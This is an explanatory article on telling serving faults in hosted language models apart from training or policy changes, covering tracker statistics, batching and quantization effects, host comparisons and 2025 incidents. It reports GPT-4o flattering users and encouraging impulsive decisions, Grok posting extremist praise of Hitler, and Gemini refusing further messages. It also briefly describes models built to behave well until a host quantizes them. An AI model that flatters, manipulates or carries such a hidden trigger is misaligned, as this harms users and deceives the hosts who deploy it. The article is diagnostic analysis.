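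A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5 percent level will raise about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent declines. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by using e-values. Each new batch of results gives an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed, and the monitor multiplies these together. If nothing changes, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often someone checks.

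Marginlab always uses the newest release of Claude Code. This suits a tracker meant to measure what customers get, but a drop in its scores could come from the harness, the system prompt, the model or the servers. The tasks also can't cover every way people work. Claude Code's March 2026 caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a tracker that ran each task without a break would never have triggered it.

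In *Introducing* (2026), Benenson announced another tracker, Code Canary, after finding it hard to tell whether the task, the project's existing code or the model had caused a bad session. Such trackers can be short-lived. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### How many tasks a fault requires

The number of tasks a tracker needs depends mainly on the size of the drop. Suppose the normal pass rate is 60 percent, and the tracker compares two periods with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, it needs about this many tasks in each period:

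$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a three-point drop, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2451 = 0.4851. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.03² gives about 4,200.

| What happens | New pass rate | Tasks per period | Time at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
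| Pass rate falls by 3 points | 57% | 4,200 | 12 weeks |
| A fault ruins 0.8% of requests | 59.52% | 164,000 | 9 years |
| A fault ruins 16% of requests | 50.4% | 420 | 8 or 9 days |

The last two rows use the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Claude's routing bug affected at the start and in its worst hour. The episode lasted about six weeks. A tracker running 50 tasks a day couldn't have detected the bug's early phase, and the peak would have ended long before the tracker collected 420 results.

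These figures assume that each task is a single request, that a ruined request always fails, that the fault affects the same share of requests throughout the period, and that task results are independent of each other. If the faulty server only halves the chance of success, the test needs about 655,000 tasks instead of 164,000. A tracker with a very long record of the normal pass rate needs only about half as many new tasks. Repeating the same tasks in both periods can also help, because differences in task difficulty then affect the comparison less.

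Programming tasks usually involve many requests, which could make a rare fault easier to find. If a task takes 50 requests, each routed to a server separately, and one bad answer ruins the task, then a fault in 0.8 percent of requests ruins a third of the tasks. The pass rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, and a tracker needs only about 100 tasks per period to detect the drop. But Claude's routing was sticky, so all 50 requests would tend to go to the same server. The fault would then ruin only about 0.8 percent of the tasks, and the tracker would again need 164,000 per period.

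Stickiness can also make the results of different tasks depend on each other. Suppose the tracker runs 50 tasks per session, all on the same server. If 16 percent of sessions land on a faulty server, the tracker needs about 2,400 tasks per period instead of 420. If it treats the tasks as independent, its error bars for the faulty period will be about three times too narrow.

The blocks also make the fault easier to recognize when looking at each session separately. A healthy server with a 60 percent pass rate would essentially never fail 50 tasks in a row, so one such session would be stronger evidence than a small dip in the monthly average. The tracker has to start many separate sessions to benefit from this.

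If the router assigns whole accounts to servers or models, the tracker also needs many accounts. With 0.8 percent of accounts affected, a tracker with only one account has a 99.2 percent chance of missing the problem, no matter how many tasks it runs.

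## Experiments and comparisons that hold the weights fixed

External tests rarely reveal why a chatbot service has changed. With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep the weights fixed and change one part of the serving setup, such as the batch size, the type of chip or the number format. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, that part caused the difference.

### One prompt, a thousand answers

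Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. That setting should produce the same text every time, but the engine returned 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Later near-ties between candidate tokens must have split the answers further.

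The company blamed the changing batch size, which affects how a kernel divides up its sums and therefore how it rounds them. To test this, it wrote kernels that add the same numbers in the same order no matter how many requests are in the batch, a property called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Since the model and the prompt hadn't changed, this is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation on that server.

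The fix for multiplying tables of numbers is to divide the work the same way at every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20 percent. Attention, the step in which the model combines a new token with stored results for all the earlier ones, is harder to fix. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier tokens. A normal kernel might divide them into four pieces of 250 when many cores are idle and two pieces of 500 when few are, which gives different partial sums. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, with the remaining 232 in the last piece. On a busy chip, one core may process several pieces in turn, but the partial sums stay the same.

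In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. The company had not put much effort into speed, so the gap could shrink, but the slowdown gives a busy chatbot service a reason to accept some variation.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different GPU designs, and proposes restricting all the arithmetic to a standardized operation that gives the same result on each. A company that uses several GPU designs would need something like this to make its answers fully repeatable.

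### One exam on twelve setups

The Feynman answers differed in wording, but "New York City" was not a worse answer. Yuan and colleagues measured whether rounding can also change a model's test scores. They tested four small models, two of them reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They ran each model through several tests on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

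One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the standard deviation of scores across setups, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem on each of six setups and averaged the results.

| Model | One run at temperature zero, bf16 | One run at temperature zero, fp32 | Average of 64 sampled runs, bf16 |
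|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.42 |

Two setups could easily differ by more than 9.15 points, since that figure is a standard deviation. But the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and tossing a coin for each one would produce about the same spread. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only 1.04 points.

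Answer length also varied across the setups. On a typical AIME problem, the standard deviation was about 9,000 tokens for the reasoning models and 100 to 200 for the other two. Someone who got a much shorter answer than the day before might well conclude that the company had cut the thinking time. Rounding affects reasoning models more because they write more, which gives them more chances to hit a near-tie, and because their two most likely tokens are often very close in probability.

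The last column, which matters most for the argument about nerfing, shows that no model's score varied by as much as one point when averaged over 64 runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining spread to limited precision, but chance could explain it. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, and all four models are below that. For the first model, the spread was larger in fp32 (0.74) than in bf16 (0.37). Rounding seems to change which problems a model gets right on a particular run, without making it better or worse at mathematics.

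Higher precision makes single runs much more repeatable. In bf16, more than 90 percent of one reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed at some point in the text between setups, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32. Full fp32 doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This kept the share of differing answers below 3.4 percent and used about a third less memory than full fp32.

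### Quantization and flipped answers

Quantization usually rounds much more coarsely than bf16, and is commonly defended on the grounds that benchmark scores hardly change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) confirms that scores usually stay within 2 percent, but finds that at least 5 percent of the answers can still change, which it calls flips. One quantization method it tested caused almost no flips, while the others flipped up to 13.6 percent of answers.

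Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After quantization, it gets 50 of those wrong but gets 50 others right that it had missed. The score is still 70 percent, even though 100 answers have flipped. The flips probably balance because near-ties can break either way, as in ordinary rounding.

Users may notice a change even when a model's score holds steady. In the same paper, the compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals on a conversation test called MT-Bench, both when the researchers read the responses themselves and when GPT-4 judged them. Errors can build up in a conversation because it takes hundreds of decisions, while a multiple-choice question takes only one.

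*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) offers a way to estimate flips from the model's probabilities. It uses the total variation between the original probabilities $p_i$ and the new ones $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the probability of "honey" falls from 0.80 to 0.77 and that of "wax" rises from 0.20 to 0.23, the total variation is 0.03. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed versions of models, the share of choices that flipped was close to the average total variation. Theory allows several times more flips, so the match is an empirical pattern of compression and may not hold for a bug.

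An average of 0.03 would therefore mean that about 3 percent of the model's token choices flip. If they flipped independently, only about one 100-token answer in 21 would stay the same. Most of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but a user comparing old and new answers would see that nearly every answer had changed.

### Size and direction

Since correct servers also produce flips, a tester who finds some needs to know whether there are too many and whether they favor one side. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method, addresses the direction. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right, then

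$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

When flips are independent and equally likely to go either way, $z$ falls between −2 and 2 about 95 percent of the time. The table shows three cases with 100 flips in 1,000 answers.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 points | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | −2 points | 2 |
| 80 | 20 | −6 points | 6 |

Rounding could plausibly produce the even split. A split of 80 to 20 needs another explanation, such as a fault or very coarse quantization.

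To judge the size of an effect, a tester first has to count how many answers flip when nothing is wrong. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for two models that choose between fixed options. They counted the flips caused by switching engines, restarting the server and changing the batch, and attributed only the excess to quantization. If ordinary changes flip 3 percent of answers and a quantized model flips 5 percent, quantization accounts for about two percentage points, not all five.

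Counting right and wrong answers can miss some consistent shifts in a model's behavior. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Quantization to 4 bits flipped 265 of 9,000 answers and barely changed the accuracy. But it could move the scores behind the answers toward those the model gave when an average image replaced the real one. The compressed model was apparently relying slightly less on the image, and most of that shift was too small to change an answer.

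### Can batching change a refusal?

Users are most likely to suspect a new policy when a chatbot's refusals change. In principle, a rounding error could cause such a change if "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure" are almost equally likely to be the first word of an answer.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested small open models for this effect. The tests used harmful requests and other safety prompts, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions for comparison. The temperature was zero, so sampling couldn't explain why a prompt's answer differed between batches if it did.

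In the first test, which used three models, an automatic scorer flagged changes on 0.51 percent of the safety prompts and 0.14 percent of the ordinary questions. A human reviewer checked 63 of the changed answers and found a real change in behavior in only 17, which weakens the evidence that refusals are especially vulnerable. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, or roughly one prompt in 600.

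A larger test of 15 models also found no special weakness in safety answers, which changed about as often as the others. The rate of safety flips ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models. The models whose wording changed most with the batch also had the most safety flips, as expected if near-ties caused them.

The direction of the flips is harder to interpret. A third test kept the batch size at eight and changed which other requests were in the batch. The table counts the flips in all three tests, with $z$ calculated from the counts. (The counts for the first test come from before the human review.)

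| Test | To a safer answer | To a less safe answer | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, different batch sizes | 18 | 26 | −1.2 |
| Fifteen models, different batch sizes | 159 | 81 | 5.0 |
| Different requests in the batch | 3 | 28 | −4.5 |

Two of these splits look too lopsided to be chance, but they lean in opposite directions. The $z$ values may exaggerate the imbalance, because each prompt ran under several conditions and a single near-tie could produce several flips. Kadadekar's interpretation that the direction depends on the model seems right. A particular model may refuse slightly more often in large batches, but batching doesn't make models in general stricter or more permissive.

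The best evidence that the kernels caused the flips comes from a smaller experiment. Kadadekar took 55 answers whose scores had changed in the first test and ran them again on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. 22 of the scores changed again with the ordinary kernels, but with batch-invariant kernels no scores changed and the text of every answer stayed the same.

These results are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Most of the models had between one and three billion weights, a single reviewer made the corrections, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to very large models or to sampling at normal temperatures. The test of different requests in the batch could have missed an overall effect smaller than 4.7 points, and the requests were confirmed to have shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases.

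Still, a commercial model would have to be hundreds of times more sensitive to batching for it to explain a large change in refusals, such as the 75-percentage-point drop in the share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered between March and June 2023. A few flips in a thousand can produce a screenshot of a model refusing a request and then complying an hour later, but users in general wouldn't notice a new pattern.

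Quantization could matter more than batching. Kadadekar reports that it had a much larger effect in related tests on the same equipment, and recommends checking it first. Kadadekar also cites Hong and colleagues (2024) for evidence that compression can change a model's safety behavior in ways that ordinary tasks don't reveal. A host that tested its compressed model only on mathematics and coding could therefore change what the model refuses without knowing it.

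Kadadekar also mentions work on attackers who exploit quantization. Quantization rounds many slightly different weights to the same number, so someone could in principle publish a model that behaves well until a host quantizes it. The attacker would have intended the change in behavior, but the host would have had no part in the plan.

### gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts

These experiments compare servers that work as designed. Many companies host the same open-weight models, which allows a less controlled comparison that includes real mistakes. Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025, customers noticed that it seemed better on some hosts than on others. Liang (2025), in *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation*, reports that OpenAI's Romain Huet acknowledged that correctness could vary a bit between hosts.

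Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company ran the 2025 AIME at each of 11 hosts 32 times, with reasoning effort set to high. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3 percent (28 of 30 problems). Parasail scored 90.0 percent, Groq 86.7, Amazon 83.3 and Microsoft's Azure 80.0. CompactifAI came last with 36.7 percent, but it sells heavily compressed models, so it probably wasn't running the original weights.

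Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by 20 August Azure scored 93.3 percent, matching the leaders.

To a customer, this fault would have looked the same as a deliberate change. Azure's customers got medium effort instead of high, as Claude Code's users did in March 2026, but only because Microsoft hadn't updated a program. A customer who noticed the shorter thinking would have been wrong to conclude that Microsoft was trying to save money.

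Azure's shortfall was about 13 points. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, rounding alone could produce a gap that large between two single runs of a similar exam, so a tester who ran the exam once at each host couldn't have told a fault from chance. Between two averages of 32 runs, however, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 1.5 points. Medians vary slightly more, but 13 points is still far too large a gap to attribute to chance.

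Amazon's low score has no published explanation. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, cites results from Artificial Analysis that also put Amazon's service 6.3 points behind the leader on difficult science questions and 4.9 percent behind on a test of following instructions. Random variation is less likely to put the same host behind on three tests than on one, so the results suggest a fault or a poor setting, though they don't show which.

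Willison would like a conformance suite, a set of test cases that any host could run to check its implementation. He notes that this would be easy if models gave repeatable answers, since any difference from the expected text would indicate a mistake. Because they don't, small faults can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. OpenAI did add a compatibility test to the model's code repository. The test checks things like whether a host has formatted tool calls correctly.

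### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

Tool calls are especially easy to break because a model that wants to search the web or run a program has to write its request in an exact format that other software can read. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that hosts differed in how well they handled these requests, and published a test called K2 Vendor Verifier.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running this test on the vLLM engine. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 successful tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no formatting errors. The downloaded weights produced only 218 on vLLM.

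The main cause was that prompts lacked the marker that should end a Kimi prompt and open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed the model's formatting code only the options that the code explicitly declared, and the option that adds this marker wasn't among them. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer found the fault by assembling the prompt by hand and sending it to the model directly, which fixed most of the failures.

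Another fault affected conversations that included earlier tool calls with no accompanying text. The engine converted the empty text into a list, and the formatting code then inserted the list into the prompt as programming notation, including the brackets.

The engine also discarded some usable tool calls. Kimi labels its calls in the style "functions.search:2", but if the conversation contained labels in another system's style, it sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". The program that reads the labels failed when there was no dot, and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

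After Moonshot corrected the formatting code, without changing the weights, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The earlier loss of five calls in six was far larger than any rounding effect in the experiments above, and the failures were all in the same direction.

Leaving out the marker that starts the assistant's turn might also weaken refusals, because models learn to refuse mainly in their role as the assistant. The test counted only tool calls, so this is a guess, but a formatting fault seems more likely than a rounding error to cause an apparent change in values.

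More than 300 calls still broke the rules after the repairs. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to tokens that fit the available tools, so the official service's perfect record is partly due to the software around the model. A customer who moved to another host and saw invented tool calls would be seeing a tendency the model already had with the same weights.

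A host can format every tool call correctly and still differ from the original service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists November 2025 results for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks, all correctly formatted. The gap of 255 calls is larger than chance would normally produce, so the model was apparently somewhat less likely to call tools on Fireworks. Moonshot allows for some disagreement about when to call a tool, since its own two services don't match exactly.

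Moonshot later widened the test to cover other skills. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking. But Moonshot also found widespread differences between hosts that these settings didn't explain.

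The new test therefore checks the settings first. It also includes a five-minute check of image reading and a long mathematics exam, which Moonshot chose because cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show in short answers appear in long ones. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a host could reasonably run it before a release but not after every small change.

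### The hosts in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) has since started a regular comparison called the Endpoint Accuracy Index. The company runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, gives every host the same tests, and reports each host's results as a percentage of the reference results. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* counts tool calls, hard academic questions and questions about long documents equally.

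When the index launched in August 2026, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. With GLM-5.2, the main problem was limits on output length. Some hosts cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on tool calls, compared with 37 percent for the reference, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.

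These results reflect both faults and choices. An output limit is normally the host's choice, made to control costs, while a program that misreads tool calls is a fault. Fewer reasoning tokens could be either, as Azure's old software showed. The index measures the loss in each case, but the host would have to explain the cause.

An average can also hide a serious problem. A host that scored 22 percent on tool calls, where the reference scored 37, would be at 59 percent of the reference on that test, but if it matched the reference on the other two, its overall index would still be 86 percent. A customer who used the model only to chat might never notice, but one whose product relied on tool calls would find it close to useless.

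A later page, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, covers 15 hosts. Ten appear to reach at least 97 percent of the reference. The table compares some of the hosts' scores with their AIME results from 2025. The last column measures something different from the other two, so only large changes in a host's position mean much.

| Host | AIME, first test, August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Share of reference, autumn 2026 |
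|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | Not included | 83.3% | 78% |

Amazon's score of 104 percent probably reflects chance or slightly more favorable settings, since Amazon can't have better weights than OpenAI released. Amazon had one of the lowest scores in 2025 and now has the highest, while Together AI has gone from the top group to second from last. A host's good result one year is evidently a poor guide to how it will run the same model the next.

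## Telling a serving fault from a change in training, instructions or policy

Outsiders measured Azure's shortfall on gpt-oss-120b, but someone at Microsoft had to confirm that an old version of vLLM caused it. An engineer with access to the servers, logs and weights can use six checks to find such a cause. Each check rules out some possible causes, and the engineer usually needs several.

Suppose that on Monday a chatbot refuses 2 percent of harmless questions about medicine doses, and on Wednesday it refuses 12 percent. The company may have tightened its rules, released new weights that make it too cautious, worded a new system prompt badly, or broken something on the servers.

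### Six checks

The deployment log lists the company's changes to the service and their times. If refusals jumped between two and three o'clock on Tuesday, an engineer can rule out anything that went live after three. Earlier changes are harder to rule out, because companies release many changes gradually and some faults appear only when something later triggers them. The jump may also show when a problem got worse rather than when it began. Complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, the day a load-balancing change worsened a routing bug that was already 24 days old.

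The engineer can also compare regions, chips and products. An overall rate of 12 percent could come from five regions of equal size, four at 2 percent and one at 52 percent. If all five run the same weights and system prompt, neither can explain the difference, and the engineer should look at what else is unusual about the fifth. The weights may differ if the company is releasing new ones one region at a time. In the Codex investigation, OpenAI used statistical models to look for such patterns. Tibo says the models related hourly user retention to factors including the program version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan.

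To test the serving software directly, an engineer can take a saved request that went wrong and replay it with the same weights on a reference implementation, a simple version of the inference software that the company trusts. It makes sense to check the input first, since this can reveal a wrong template or a missing message before anyone reads an answer. The Codex team, for example, compared the raw tokens that reached the engine under versions of OpenAI's API from several months.

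If the input is right, the engineer runs it 100 times on each system. If the live engine refuses 52 times and the reference refuses twice, the weights and the prompt are not the cause, because both systems used the same ones. If both refuse 52 times, the engine is not the cause. If both refuse twice, something outside the engine, such as a safety classifier, is probably blocking the answers. The replay is less conclusive if the reference shares code with the live engine, since both may have the same fault.

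Comparing token probabilities helps locate a fault inside the engine. The engineer gives both systems the same prompt and the same unfinished answer, so that one random choice can't make their outputs diverge, and then compares their probabilities for the next token. In the "Bees make" example, "gravel" should have a probability of 0.5 percent.

| "Gravel" on the reference | "Gravel" on the live engine | How often the live engine writes it | Where to look |
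|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 50% | The calculation of the probabilities |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | The sampling code |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The weights or the prompt |

Claude's corruption bug would probably have matched the top row and its compiler bug the middle one.

To test the system prompt, the engineer can remove one line at a time and measure the refusals again, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. If refusals fall, the line matters, but it may matter even if they don't, because another line may be enough to cause the refusals on its own. Testing every combination of lines is impractical, since a 20-line prompt has more than a million.

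Rolling back, or restoring an earlier version, is the closest thing to an experiment on the live service. It is most informative when done one component at a time. If restoring the old server software ends the refusals while the new weights stay in place, the new weights can't have caused them on their own. A company with angry customers has good reason to restore everything at once, but it then learns less about the cause.

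None of these checks can identify a policy change, because a change is a matter of policy only if someone intended it. If the checks show that someone changed the safety classifier's threshold, for example, the engineer still has to read the change request or ask the person who made the change to find out whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

Outsiders can do parts of this.

| Check | What an outsider can do |
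|---|---|
| Match the onset to the deployment log | Compare the dates of complaints with release notes and status pages, which may leave out the change that matters |
| Compare platforms, regions and hardware | Compare apps, APIs, cloud services and accounts, but rarely chips |
| Replay requests on a reference | Only for open-weight models |
| Compare token probabilities | Only if the API returns them, and for closed models only against the tester's own earlier records |
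| Remove lines from the system prompt | Only where users can edit it |
| Roll back | Install an older version of a program, or choose an older model that the company still offers |

Three incidents from 2025 show how hard it is to skip these checks and go by the symptom.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company edited the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous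 model on Monday.

Even an OpenAI employee misread the symptom. After the Sunday fix, Aidan McLaughlin wrote that GPT-4o had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", which looked like a very likely cause of the flattery. But OpenAI later confirmed that this line wasn't the cause, and other observers said it had been there for much longer than the problem.

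McLaughlin's mistake was understandable because the new prompt did help. But an instruction can restrain a habit that came from training, so a successful prompt change doesn't show that the old prompt was at fault. Restoring the old model gives better evidence of the cause. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also found the new model slightly "off" before its release, so a fault introduced during the rollout couldn't explain what they noticed.

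The evidence is weaker on which training change was responsible, because the rollback removed them all together. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change "may have played a part".

### Grok's extremist posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed in effect for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations and blamed three lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI's claim that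 the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

If this is right, it was a serving fault, although somebody had originally written the inserted text on purpose. The posts alone could not have shown this, because they would have looked much the same if Grok had learned extremism in training, if xAI had adopted a looser policy, or if users had goaded it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, initially favored the last explanation, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

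xAI's other statements also fit poorly with a cause outside the model. The first one, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), mentions xAI's training and its ability to "update the model". On 12 July, the day xAI's explanation appeared, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces both messages.

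xAI had also changed Grok's instructions deliberately a few days earlier. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, over the 4 July weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. That sentence isn't among the three that xAI blamed. Czopek thinks that Grok's training probably played a role as well.

The explanations are compatible. The three lines don't mention Hitler, so that content must have come from the posts Grok was answering or from its weights. xAI's ablations could show that Grok behaved better without the lines, but not that any model would have behaved so badly with them. Giving an earlier version of Grok the same lines and posts would help test this. If that version stayed civil, the newer weights would be part of the cause.

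### Gemini's self-loathing

Between June and August 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted replies in which the chatbot failed at a task and then insulted itself. Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code* describes one case in which it wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports that on 7 August, Google's Logan Kilpatrick called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. He gave no further details, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025).

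Gemini's eighty repetitions look mechanical, but a loop doesn't explain why it repeated those words rather than, say, a line of code. The repetition also isn't clear evidence of a broken server, because models can repeat themselves even when the software works correctly.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested nine models by repeatedly rejecting their answers. In one test, each model was given number puzzles with no solution and told seven times that it was wrong. A second model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. With Gemma 27B, an open-weight Google model, more than 70 percent of these conversations reached 5 or higher. For every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became self-critical, but its replies didn't become incoherent as Gemma's did.

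To find where Gemma's distress came from, the researchers compared the finished model with its base model, the version before the post-training that turns it into an assistant. They had both models continue the same neutral openings of answers. The continuations were highly distressed 6 percent of the time for the finished Gemma, 2 percent for its base model, and 0 percent for the finished versions of two other companies' models. These figures come from only ten openings, each continued 50 times, but they suggest that post-training made Gemma's distress more common. A fault on Google's servers can't explain the difference, because the researchers had the weights themselves.

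The researchers couldn't do the same with Gemini, whose weights are secret. The evidence that training caused its behavior is Gemini's resemblance to Gemma and how reliably the tests provoked the behavior. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and the third was in Anthropic's fellowship program. They also used a Claude model to rate the replies. An OpenAI model rated 78 percent of a sample of 260 replies within one point of Claude's ratings, so bias in the ratings probably doesn't explain the findings.

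Kilpatrick may not have been wrong to say "looping bug", because engineers also call training problems bugs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses the term "model bugs", and Willison calls GPT-4o's flattery a bug. But many readers would take "looping bug" to mean that the model was fine and a program had got stuck, and nothing in Kilpatrick's post ruled out that reading.

### The wrong cure

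A company that mistakes a serving fault for a trained habit may retrain the model or rewrite its rules. Suppose a faulty chat template caused the refusals about medicine doses, and the company trains the model to refuse less until refusals are back at 2 percent. Nobody looks for the fault because the symptom is gone. When somebody repairs the template a year later, the model refuses too rarely and may give out doses it should withhold.

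OpenAI may have come close to mistaking a software fault for model behavior in Codex. During the October 2025 investigation, its engineers noticed that GPT-5-Codex kept retrying slow tasks with longer time limits. Tibo attributes this to the model's persistence and says that OpenAI was working on models that handle long-running processes better. But *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) describes a fault in the Codex program that had been slowing some users' tools since 1 October.

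The program removed settings that tell other software where to find libraries. Without those settings, some mathematical software silently switched to slower code. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. Only developers with certain setups had the problem, and there is no evidence that the slow tasks OpenAI examined came from them. If some did, better training would have taught the model to tolerate a programming error. OpenAI had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onward without finding the fault, which was introduced in version 0.43, possibly because its tests did not use the affected libraries.

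The opposite mistake is to treat a training problem as a programming error. Google could stop Gemini's loops with a filter that ends an answer after the fifth identical sentence, but the model would still tend to insult itself, and that tendency might take another form. Soligo and colleagues quote a reply in which Gemini Flash refused to respond to any more messages that said "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

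Even retraining may only partly fix the problem. The same researchers trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which cut its highly distressed replies from 35 to 0.3 percent. But when they had the retrained model continue a reply that was already a breakdown, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly distressed. The researchers would prefer Google to change the original training.

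A training problem can also carry over into the next model while the company looks for the cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. The increase didn't seem alarming, but the word kept becoming more common. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

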